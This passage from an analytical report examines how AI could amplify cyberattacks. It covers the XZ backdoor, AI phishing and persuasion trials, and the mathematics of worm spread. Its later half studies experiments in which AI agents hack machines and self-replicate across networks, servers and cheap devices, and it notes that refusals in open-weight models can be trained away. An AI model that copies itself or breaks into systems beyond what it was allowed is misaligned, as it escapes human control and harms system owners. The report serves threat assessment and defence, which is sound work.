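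In the summer of 2022, other accounts began pressing Collin to hand over the project. *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit* names two of them, Dennis Ens and Jigar Kumar. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could care about XZ, that it was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone else's approval.

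Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Jia Tan used this position to hide a backdoor in a part of XZ that OpenSSH, the remote login program, loads on Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and similar systems. Whoever controlled the backdoor could run any command on such a machine without logging in. If the backdoor had reached ordinary users, the attacker would have had roughly what an elite exploit provides, without having to find a flaw.

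The code went into new versions of XZ in early 2024. Most Linux distributors test new versions before passing them on to users, so Jia Tan and another account, Hans Jansen, urged the distributors to hurry. In late March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, was trying to make his computer run faster when he noticed a program using more processing power than it should. He traced the problem to the backdoor and reported it publicly.

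The attack took more than two years of useful programming, several invented people and a maintainer who badly needed help. An attacker that thought faster could have written all the code, including the backdoor, in days. It might also have avoided the programming mistake that made the backdoor slow enough to be noticed, and then the attack could well have succeeded.

An AI attacker would have had more trouble gaining trust faster. Collin shared control only after months of reliable work from Jia Tan, and a stranger who delivered two years of contributions in a week would have attracted attention. The distributors also had their own release schedules. But an AI attacker could try to gain the trust of hundreds of projects at the same time. Each attempt would still take many months, but the waiting periods would overlap. Maintainers may also be warier of helpful strangers since XZ, which would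 make the wait longer.

### What AI adds to deception

In small trials, AI models have caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30 and 44 per cent of recipients clicked the link in emails that GPT wrote, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using expert rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary scam emails, 54 per cent for both those from human experts and those from a fully automated AI system, and 56 per cent for those from AI with some human help.

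If the four groups were equal, each had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54 per cent could easily be between 35 and 73 per cent. The models are also two years old. The trial is decent evidence that personalised emails work much better than generic ones and that a machine can write them cheaply, but it cannot show which of the two writers is better.

After someone clicks a phishing link, the attacker still has to obtain a password or run some code, and then get past any other checks the organisation has. Verizon reports that the median click rate in companies' own phishing exercises is 1.4 per cent. At that rate, an email to 1,000 employees would get about 14 clicks, and an intruder may need only one. Better-written emails therefore matter most against small or carefully chosen groups, where the attacker cannot rely on sending many emails.

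There is little sign so far that AI-written phishing has made break-ins more common. Verizon examined 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the entry techniques they sought help with, yet its share of breaches stayed at 16 per cent. Verizon takes this as a hint that AI help is not raising the success rate against organisations. Kutscher likewise does not consider breaches in 2025 to have been the direct result of AI. However, phishing's steady share could hide a rise in total attacks, and Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, before the strongest current models.

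*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary people raised it by 5.

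AI seems to have won through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When AI had to match the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

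AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while AI increased them by 21 pence. The gain in agreement faded from 13 points to 2 over five to ten months, but that would matter little to an intruder who needs someone to act only once.

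But these participants had volunteered for a conversation that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and they had little to lose by agreeing. An employee who resets a password for a stranger is breaking a rule and may lose their job. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach its targets, because many communication systems require authentication or other checks. Neither they nor the phishing researchers tested whether AI could get into an organisation by persuading its staff.

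Deceiving people by telephone may be harder for AI than deceiving them by text. A criminal group that overlaps with the one known as Scattered Spider rings help desks, pretends to be an employee and asks for a new password or a change to the account's second login check. An AI can't deliver 300 words in a second over the telephone, so it would lose most of the advantage it had in the experiments. If the result for slowed-down AI carries over to speech, an AI caller would be about as convincing as a very good human one. Its main advantage over a criminal gang would be that it could make thousands of calls at once.

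## How fast and how far conventional worms spread

A human intruder usually works through an organisation machine by machine. A worm can spread much faster, because every machine it infects starts attacking others. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 web servers in roughly 14 hours. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that a security company had published a month earlier.

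### The logistic model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) built a simple model of this kind of growth in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*. In it, *N* is the number of vulnerable and reachable machines, and *a* is the fraction of them that the worm has infected by time *t*, in hours, so the number of infected machines is *N a*.

At the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean, each infected machine finds and infects *K* others per hour. Later, many of the machines it finds already have the worm. Only the fraction 1 − *a* is still clean, so the rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*). In a short time *dt*, the number of new infections is

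*N da* = (*N a*) × *K*(1 − *a*) × *dt*

Dividing by *N* and *dt* gives

*da*/*dt* = *K a*(1 − *a*)

To solve this, put everything containing *a* on one side and integrate, which gives ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) = *K*(*t* − *T*). The constant *T* is the moment when the worm has infected half the machines. Rearranging gives the logistic curve, which biologists also use for epidemics:

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *T*)))

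While *a* is small, the infection doubles every 0.69/*K* hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth then slows as fewer uninfected machines remain.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the Code Red traffic that reached one organisation's network, and got *K* = 1.8 per hour. At that rate infections double every 23 minutes. For one infected machine out of 360,000, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) is about −12.8, so the worm takes 12.8/1.8, or about seven hours, to infect half of them. This agrees well with the actual timing. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, so it must have started around 10:00, and the fitted midpoint is just before 17:00.

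Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models* gives a longer doubling time of 37 minutes, which would put the midpoint more than 11 hours after the start. This is hard to reconcile with traffic that stopped growing a few hours before midnight. The paper's own fit to a second set of measurements also has *K* = 1.8.

Code Red chose its targets at random from about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. If each copy tries *s* addresses per hour, then *K* = *s* × *N* / 4.3 billion. A *K* of 1.8 corresponds to about six attempts per second by each copy. The worm's author can raise *K* by making the worm try addresses faster or attack software that more machines run.

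Repairs lower both *K* and the ceiling, because both depend on *N*. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, its *K* was only about 0.7, so the number of infected machines took about an hour to double. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. Serazzi and Zanero cite a count of 275,000 infected machines at the August peak, about three quarters of the July total, so fewer machines may have been repaired than that.

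The model assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak, that every infected machine attacks at the same rate, and that any machine can reach any other. It still describes Code Red well because the outbreak was short and the worm targeted public web servers.

### What better design changes

The first version of Code Red, released on 13 July, hardly spread. Its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy attacked the same addresses in the same order. Six days later, a version without that mistake infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

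Greater skill mostly makes a worm spread faster. If Code Red's *K* had been ten times higher, the worm would have infected half its targets in 43 minutes, and if it had been a hundred times higher, in about four minutes. In both cases it would still have stopped at about 360,000 machines.

Staniford and colleagues proposed several ways to make worms spread faster. The first infections take up most of a worm's time. Code Red would have needed about five of its seven hours to infect the first 10,000 machines. An attacker can skip that phase by preparing a list of likely targets in advance. Copies of the worm can also divide up the remaining addresses to avoid repeatedly trying the same ones. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm that used both methods and tried 100 addresses per second finished spreading in roughly 15 minutes.

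A clever design can also let a worm reach machines that a simpler one would miss. Nimda, released in September 2001, spread by at least five methods, including email, infected web pages and back doors left by an earlier worm. Many firewalls that blocked direct attacks let email through, so Nimda got into internal networks that Code Red could not reach.

A better flaw also lets a worm infect more machines. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a zero-day in Microsoft's web server software would have exposed about three million servers, roughly eight times as many as Code Red infected. An attacker that is very good at finding flaws would gain most by increasing *N* in this way. Each new flaw or route adds machines to *N*, but spreading more cleverly gains nothing once the worm has infected them all.

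### The speed limit

Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, shows how little code a fast worm needs. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single network packet, which took over a vulnerable database server without waiting for a reply. Serazzi and Zanero report that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

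Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a *K* of about 290 per hour, about 160 times Code Red's. At that rate it would have infected half of 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes, but its growth followed the model only at first, probably because its own traffic clogged the network. Its random number generator was also faulty, so a better programmer could have improved on it.

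In theory, a worm could spread much faster still. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues described a *flash worm*, which carries a list of nearly all vulnerable machines and divides it among its copies. They estimated that it could infect them all in under 30 seconds. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated one and found that it could spread far faster than that.

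In the simulation, one machine with a very fast connection sent the worm to 9,260 others, each with a list of 107 more to infect. The worm reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. A version for services that must set up a connection before receiving data took 1.3 seconds. The worm had to cross the internet twice, and a packet took 103 milliseconds on average to cross it once, so even a perfect design could have been only two or three times faster.

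These results depend on a complete and accurate list of vulnerable machines. In 2002 an attacker with a fast connection could compile one by scanning the whole internet in about two hours, but a scan slow enough to avoid attention might take months. Some entries will be out of date by the time of the attack, and if one of the 9,260 machines is not vulnerable, the worm misses the 107 machines on that machine's list. As of 2004, nobody had reported a flash worm outside a simulation.

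No human could respond to the Slammer worm in time, and its author may have been a lone hacker. A superintelligent attacker would therefore gain little against human defenders by making a worm spread faster. Against automatic defences, the fastest design may be a poor choice. Staniford, Moore and colleagues found that these defences can more easily catch a worm that sends many packets from a few machines, and that an attacker would do better to spread the work over more steps, even though the worm would be slower.

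An attacker can also give up speed almost entirely. The 2002 paper describes a *contagion* worm, which copies itself only when an infected machine connects to another during normal use. It never searches for targets, so defenders would see hardly any unusual traffic. Staniford and colleagues argued that such a worm could take over more than ten million machines through the file-sharing programs of the time. It would need skill in hiding rather than speed, so it suits an attacker whose main advantage is intelligence better than a flash worm does.

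### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

The three largest worm attacks since 2008 all used elite exploits, and none made full use of the access it gained. The machine counts below are rough figures from Halstead and Righetti.

| Worm | Machines | Time | Means of spread | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About 10 million | Launched in 2008 | Elite exploit | Its makers never used it for a major attack, for fear of prosecution |
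| WannaCry | About 230,000 | About seven hours from 12 May 2017 | Leaked NSA exploit | An accidental kill switch |
| NotPetya | About 670,000 | Launched on 27 June 2017 | Hijacked accounting software, the leaked exploit and stolen passwords | A design meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, which partly failed |

Conficker's makers, a Ukrainian criminal group, wanted a botnet they could make money from. The worm spread much further than they intended and attracted security researchers worldwide, so the group judged the botnet too dangerous to use. Conficker infected by far the most machines of the three, but its makers got much less out of it than they could have.

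Each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it. After that, copies that could reach the address stopped spreading. Because of other flaws in the code, Hutchins suspects that WannaCry escaped before its makers had finished it.

A more careful attacker would have left out the kill switch, and WannaCry would have spread further, though it is hard to say how much. It infected fewer than one in a thousand of the machines that had been vulnerable before Microsoft's patch. Some of the others had installed the patch and some were behind firewalls, but the kill switch ended the attack too early to show how many could still have been infected.

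### Why lone hackers stopped releasing large worms

Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them happened before 2005, and individual hackers probably carried out many of those. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. The other four attacks came from criminal groups or states.

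The best explanation is that defenders closed the easy routes. Most early worms travelled by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that within a year was blocking more than 90 per cent of unwanted email. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly because of worms. In 2004 it changed the default patch settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. In the model's terms, filters reduced the number of machines a worm could reach, and patches reduced the number that were vulnerable.

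Writing a worm also became more work. Halstead and Righetti cite a study by Calleja and colleagues in which the average effort to develop a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

A change in motives could be part of the explanation, since criminals who want money have good reason to avoid the attention that Conficker got. But this doesn't explain why hobbyists stopped. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99 per cent chance that at least one hobbyist would release a destructive worm in a given year if able to, and the experts they surveyed put it at 90 per cent. A lack of ability is therefore the more likely reason that none has.

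The list is weak evidence. It includes only worms publicly claimed to have caused more than $800 million in damage, which excludes attacks that infect many cheap devices but do little damage to each. Many of the damage claims came from companies or news sites that stated no method. Halstead and Righetti think the early figures are much too high, but they see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over time, so they accept the decline as real.

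### Worms in software packages

Since 2025, worms have returned in a form that doesn't need a sophisticated exploit. Programmers usually build software partly from ready-made *packages*, many of which depend on other packages. They download these from public collections such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. Anyone who controls a package maintainer's account can publish a new version, which other people's computers will then download and run.

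In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to exploit this trust. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token for npm, it logged in as that developer and added itself to their packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 infected packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 infected versions, so the agency may have counted versions.

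GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads of the worm. Xavier René-Corail of GitHub said the worm could otherwise have led to "an endless stream of attacks" (The Hacker News, 2025). He was defending GitHub's own response, and the attacks have continued. A second version hit packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman in November 2025, according to BeyondMachines. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that the group behind the worm published its source code in May 2026, and that other people probably made copies before GitHub took it down. Writing a package worm now takes much less skill than it did a year earlier.

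The largest attack in 2026 used a variant called ChainDrop. On 4 August attackers took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used data-storage package. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes how the worm used stolen npm credentials to infect every other package the maintainer could publish, and then those of other maintainers. IT Pro reports 1,381 infected versions of 444 packages, which together are downloaded more than two billion times a month. Downloads don't measure how many machines were infected, because automatic systems download the same package repeatedly and many projects keep using an older version.

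Unlike Code Red, a package worm cannot search for new victims. It spreads only when somebody installs an infected package, so *K* depends on how popular the package is and how many of its users can publish packages of their own. Defenders also remove infected packages during the outbreak, which the 2002 model does not include. If they remove a fraction *r* of the infections each hour, the early growth rate falls from *K* to *K* − *r*, and the worm dies out when *r* is larger than *K*.

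On 8 October 2026 an infected version of a package from the company Tensorlake appeared on npm. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. The keyv package had more than 600 million downloads in the month before ChainDrop, or about 150,000 every 11 minutes. When detection is this fast, an attacker's success depends heavily on whose account they steal first, and even a brilliantly written worm would probably not get far if it started in an obscure package.

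Nicholas Weaver, who co-wrote the 2002 model, told Krebs on Security (2025) that npm should require a person to approve every new version using a phishing-proof login method. He expected this to throttle such worms before they could spread. A worm would then have to wait for someone, or deceive them, at every step, so it could spread no faster than people approve releases.

GitHub announced stricter login rules that same month and has since added malware scanning, but ChainDrop still spread with stolen tokens. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm got past the scanning in four releases in September 2026.

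Other attackers have chosen to stay hidden. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes an npm worm that had been active since July 2026 when researchers discovered it in October. It hid in files too large for GitHub's search to index. The researchers found it in only 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners, a tiny number compared with ChainDrop.

An attacker with enough stolen accounts may not need a worm. In November 2026 someone used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to send test changes to 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). Password-stealing malware then ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories. The attack was automated, but there is no sign that the malware copied itself between victims. More than 10,000 of the test changes went to repositories that the hijacked account's owner did not own,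 because developers often have permission to change each other's code.

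## Worms that carry their own AI model

The worms described so far could only do what their programmers had planned. Human intruders can adapt when something fails, but each target takes skilled people's time, so they tend to concentrate on valuable ones. Attackers have therefore had to choose between reaching many machines with a fixed method and a few with a flexible one.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that AI removes this choice. A worm connected to a language model can analyse each machine it reaches, generate an attack for it, and try another if that fails. The victims' own computers can run the model, so each new infection costs the attacker almost nothing.

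### The hardware a model needs

A worm that carries its own model has to find computers powerful enough to run it. Slammer ran on any machine that had the faulty database program, but the model that Guan and colleagues used needs a *GPU*, the type of chip that runs most AI models, with 80 GB of memory. Such a chip costs roughly $25,000 to $40,000. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years and that most of them could hold the model. An attacker could use only the GPUs in machines it can reach and break into, which may be a small fraction.

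Copies of a worm can share the GPUs it captures. In Guan and colleagues' design, an infected camera that cannot run the model sends its requests to an infected machine that can. But one GPU in their tests could handle only about three to six requests at once, so a few captured GPUs cannot serve thousands of copies at full speed.

A worm could also pay for a commercial AI service with stolen accounts, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes. It would then need no GPUs of its own, but the provider could close the accounts.

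### A test network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues built a virtual company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and devices such as a camera and a printer. They planted at least one known flaw in each machine. Some flaws were famous, such as the one EternalBlue exploits, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started from a single machine with no knowledge of the network and ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

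The worm used a free model from 2025 that would probably have done badly on its own. Small models tend to lose track of what they have tried and get the details of code wrong. The harness split the attack into short steps, kept a record of failures, and gave the model notes on the relevant type of flaw. It also included ready-made tools for installing a new copy of the worm, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

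On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70 per cent. Their figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified.

Only 44 per cent of attempts succeeded. In about two thirds of the failures to exploit a flaw, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake carrying it out. Other copies of the worm could then try the same machine again. If each captured machine took one successful attempt, the worm made about 50 attempts in a whole run, or seven a day, while one copy of Code Red made nearly seven a second.

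Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. At first, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line instead of doubling at regular intervals, as it would on the logistic curve.

A likely reason is that new infections added no computing power. The team had a fixed supply of 30 GPUs outside the test network for 15 simultaneous runs. All copies of the worm shared these GPUs, so as the worm spread, more copies were waiting to use them.

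The main runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could run its model on its victims' hardware. Guan and colleagues tested this separately by giving the worm the administrator passwords for machines with GPUs. It got its own model running in 22 of 32 attempts. In 30 of the 32, it completed the simpler task of installing a copy that relied on a model running elsewhere. Across all the runs, the prototype carried out every part of the cycle, but no single run included every part.

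Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, that information included exploit instructions, so the result mainly shows that a worm can use someone else's new exploit without being rewritten. This is still useful to an attacker because organisations are slow to install fixes.

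Guan and colleagues made the network easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had a flaw and could be reached from every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. On a real network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter, and each failure would use up scarce computing time. A worm that makes only seven attempts a day cannot spread as Code Red did, with almost all of its attempts failing.

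### Copying a model onto a hacked server

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the step that the Toronto team's main runs had left out. In their experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a model had to break into a server, copy a complete AI model onto it, and get the copy to answer questions.

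The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-122B. They could not copy themselves because their developers keep the parameters secret. The results below exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
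| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this rapid rise the new part of the result. Claude's rise came entirely from better copying. Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it copied the model across in only eight and got it working in two. The earlier *RepliBench* tests showed a similar weakness. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading models could obtain computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

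Three of the four Qwen models tested copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, did so in 16 of 48, the same rate as GPT-5.4. Its main difficulty was breaking into the target, which it did in 28 runs.

Of its 82 runs, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 and produced a working copy in only 15 per cent. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and someone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals by training it further.

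The team also let Qwen3.6-27B spread along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw and installed a new copy there. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

If every copy produced another each hour, a single copy could become about a thousand in ten hours, but only if there were that many suitable servers. The experiment provided suitable targets, each with a GPU, one simple flaw and no defences. The model had the target's address, and the faulty web application contained a password for the whole server. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real applications rarely expose passwords this way. They expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs and that current open-weight models can reach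 and exploit.

A low success rate makes this bottleneck worse. A worm that succeeds a third of the time and tries each server once needs three suitable servers, on average, to make one copy. In the longer series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first machine, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. At 6 per cent, the worm would need about 17 servers per copy. It could retry a server, but that would take time and give the owner more chances to notice.

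### Running a model on television boxes

A worm would have many more potential hosts if it could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this idea for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026).

They first bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters between them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, an answer of 200 tokens takes nearly nine minutes. If an attack needs 300 such answers, as it might given Guan and colleagues' "hundreds" of calls per target, generating them would take almost two days, and reading the results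 of each step would add more time.

In the second test, a model with nine billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including Apple computers, small developer boards and specialised AI chips. A conventional worm can also run on many kinds of device, but its author has to prepare for each in advance.

The third test came closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and left them without password protection. An AI agent started on one of them and had to find the others, copy files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

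GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, though. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the cheap devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, so the models small enough for the devices could not spread on their own. If the number of TV boxes required grows in proportion to model size, the figures for the 26-billion-parameter model imply that GLM-5.2 would need more than 400, and it would probably run even more slowly.

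Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close this gap and match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The devices in the tests had no passwords, so a small model that reached this level would still have to break into real devices. Breaking into the cheapest ones may not be much harder, judging by Kimwolf, which spread mostly through off-brand TV boxes.

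Copies can also learn from one another. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This could ease the hardware problem considerably, because many TV boxes are nearly identical. Once one copy has found a way to infect a particular type, the others may need much less reasoning to do the same.

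### How fast such a worm could grow

A model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB if each parameter is stored in half a byte, a common way of compressing models. With the software to run it, the worm would be roughly 5 GB, or 13 million times as large as Slammer, which was 376 bytes.

Over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, an infected device would take 33 minutes to send a five-gigabyte model (40,000 megabits). Qwen3.5-122B, at about 119 GB, would take 13 hours, while Slammer would take less than a thousandth of a second. The new device could instead download the model from a public website, which is usually faster because home connections tend to have higher download speeds than upload speeds.

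Half an hour is very slow for a worm, but it is a small part of the total time here. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also reports that parts of the process could take days on weak hardware. A faster home connection would therefore speed up the worm much less than a faster chip or a model that needed fewer steps.

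If infections double every three days, one infected device becomes about two million in 63 days (21 doublings). That is about the size of Kimwolf, which Scripps News puts at more than two million devices. Reaching the same number would take eight hours at Code Red's doubling time of 23 minutes, and three minutes at Slammer's 8.5 seconds.

These figures assume that vulnerable devices don't run short and that nobody removes the worm, so two months is optimistic for the attacker. An attacker who already had 1,000 devices would need only 11 more doublings, or about 33 days. The two-month estimate also depends heavily on the doubling time. It would fall to three weeks if the worm doubled every day and rise to four months if it doubled every six days.

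Slow growth gives defenders time they did not have against Slammer. With a three-day doubling time, the number of infected devices grows by about 26 per cent a day, so removing about a fifth of them each day would stop the growth. To do the same against Code Red, defenders would have had to clean half the infected machines every 23 minutes. Even the slower rate may be too hard to reach for household devices, whose owners rarely know that anything is wrong.

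A more capable model is usually larger and fits on fewer machines, so more intelligence would not necessarily make the worm spread faster. A superintelligent attacker might avoid this limit by designing much better small models. It could also run a large model on a few powerful computers and send the other machines only short, ordinary programs. The worm would then spread more like a conventional one, but it would depend on those few computers, which defenders could look for and shut down.

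### Whether defenders could stop it

Defenders often stop a botnet by taking over its command servers, as Google did with XCPE. A worm that runs its own model on infected devices does not need such servers, so Zhou and Freeman expect it to be hard to shut down. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can reinfect machines that defenders have cleaned.

But Slammer had no command server either, and defenders dealt with it by blocking its traffic and repairing the vulnerable machines. They could do the same to an AI worm, but repairing one flaw may not be enough if the worm can find another way in. An owner can also stop any infected machine by unplugging it, but it is hard to persuade the owners of two million machines to do so, and to prevent reinfection when the machines are plugged back in.

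Many cheap devices cannot be repaired. Schneier told Scripps News that the only fix for some home routers is to throw them away and buy new ones. He also said that hackers already hijack household devices and that AI lets them do it at "unprecedented speed and scale". The scale is plausible, but Anthropic's estimates don't support the speed, at least for a worm that runs on the devices themselves.

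The worm's traffic should make it easier to detect. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that a worm must trade stealth against speed, since sending several gigabytes to each new device leaves visible traces. A model split between devices in different homes also requires them to exchange data constantly. Sending less data and waiting longer would reduce the traffic, but the worm would then spread even more slowly.

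Air and colleagues doubt that such traces would be enough. Their models transferred files in several ways, and companies that work with AI move large models between servers all the time. Making a new copy also took only 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intruder in the 2024 Mandiant figures the paper cites. The argument is good for data centres, where fast hardware and large transfers are normal, but less convincing for homes, where a TV box that uploads 5 GB is unusual and the worm would take days to double. Somebody would still have to monitor home traffic, which internet providers are better placed to do than households.

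None of the three experiments tested a worm against active defenders. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding, so that criminals could not use it, and it left clear signs such as repeated use of the same passwords. They say an attacker could direct the same model to find ways to avoid detection. They may well be right, but hiding would take more calls to the model, and no one yet knows how well a small model would do it. Guan and colleagues also say that even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm's reach.

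Outside experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, quotes three of them on Anthropic's tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work technically interesting but somewhat exaggerated, and said running a model on cheap televisions was not a major threat in itself. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that finds its own ways into devices and needs no central service would be much harder to stop. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth studying but that its probability was unknown.

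Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone much further in September 2026, when, according to The Korea Times, he suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year. The experiments give little support for that, because most computers on the internet are better defended than the test machines. The Korea Times also notes that Anthropic's tests did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres, where most of the powerful hardware is. The experiments do support a narrower worry about a slow worm in cheap devices that nobody maintains.

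The shortage of suitable hardware may not last. Air and colleagues expect capable models to keep shrinking while GPUs become more common. TechRadar notes that some newer security cameras and video-conferencing systems already include chips designed to run small models. A worm on those devices might not need to split its model across 15 boxes, and it could generate text much faster than 0.39 tokens per second.

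## Moving through a network: model, tools and computing budget

The first machine an intruder enters is rarely the one they want. To get from a company's web server to its customer records, they have to find the other machines on the network, gain privileges by stealing passwords or exploiting more flaws, and use each captured machine to reach the next. Security specialists call this *lateral movement*. An intruder who wants to stay must also keep the owner from noticing.

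The 2017 theft of personal data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, is a typical case. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers infected two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found plain-text passwords on one of the servers, used them to get into the database servers, and copied data from 48 databases. Equifax had rules meant to catch data leaving its network, but nobody was actively monitoring them.

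The attackers had to realise that a password stored on one machine would give them access to others, but they never needed a new flaw. A more intelligent attacker should be better at making such connections.

### How long human intruders stay hidden

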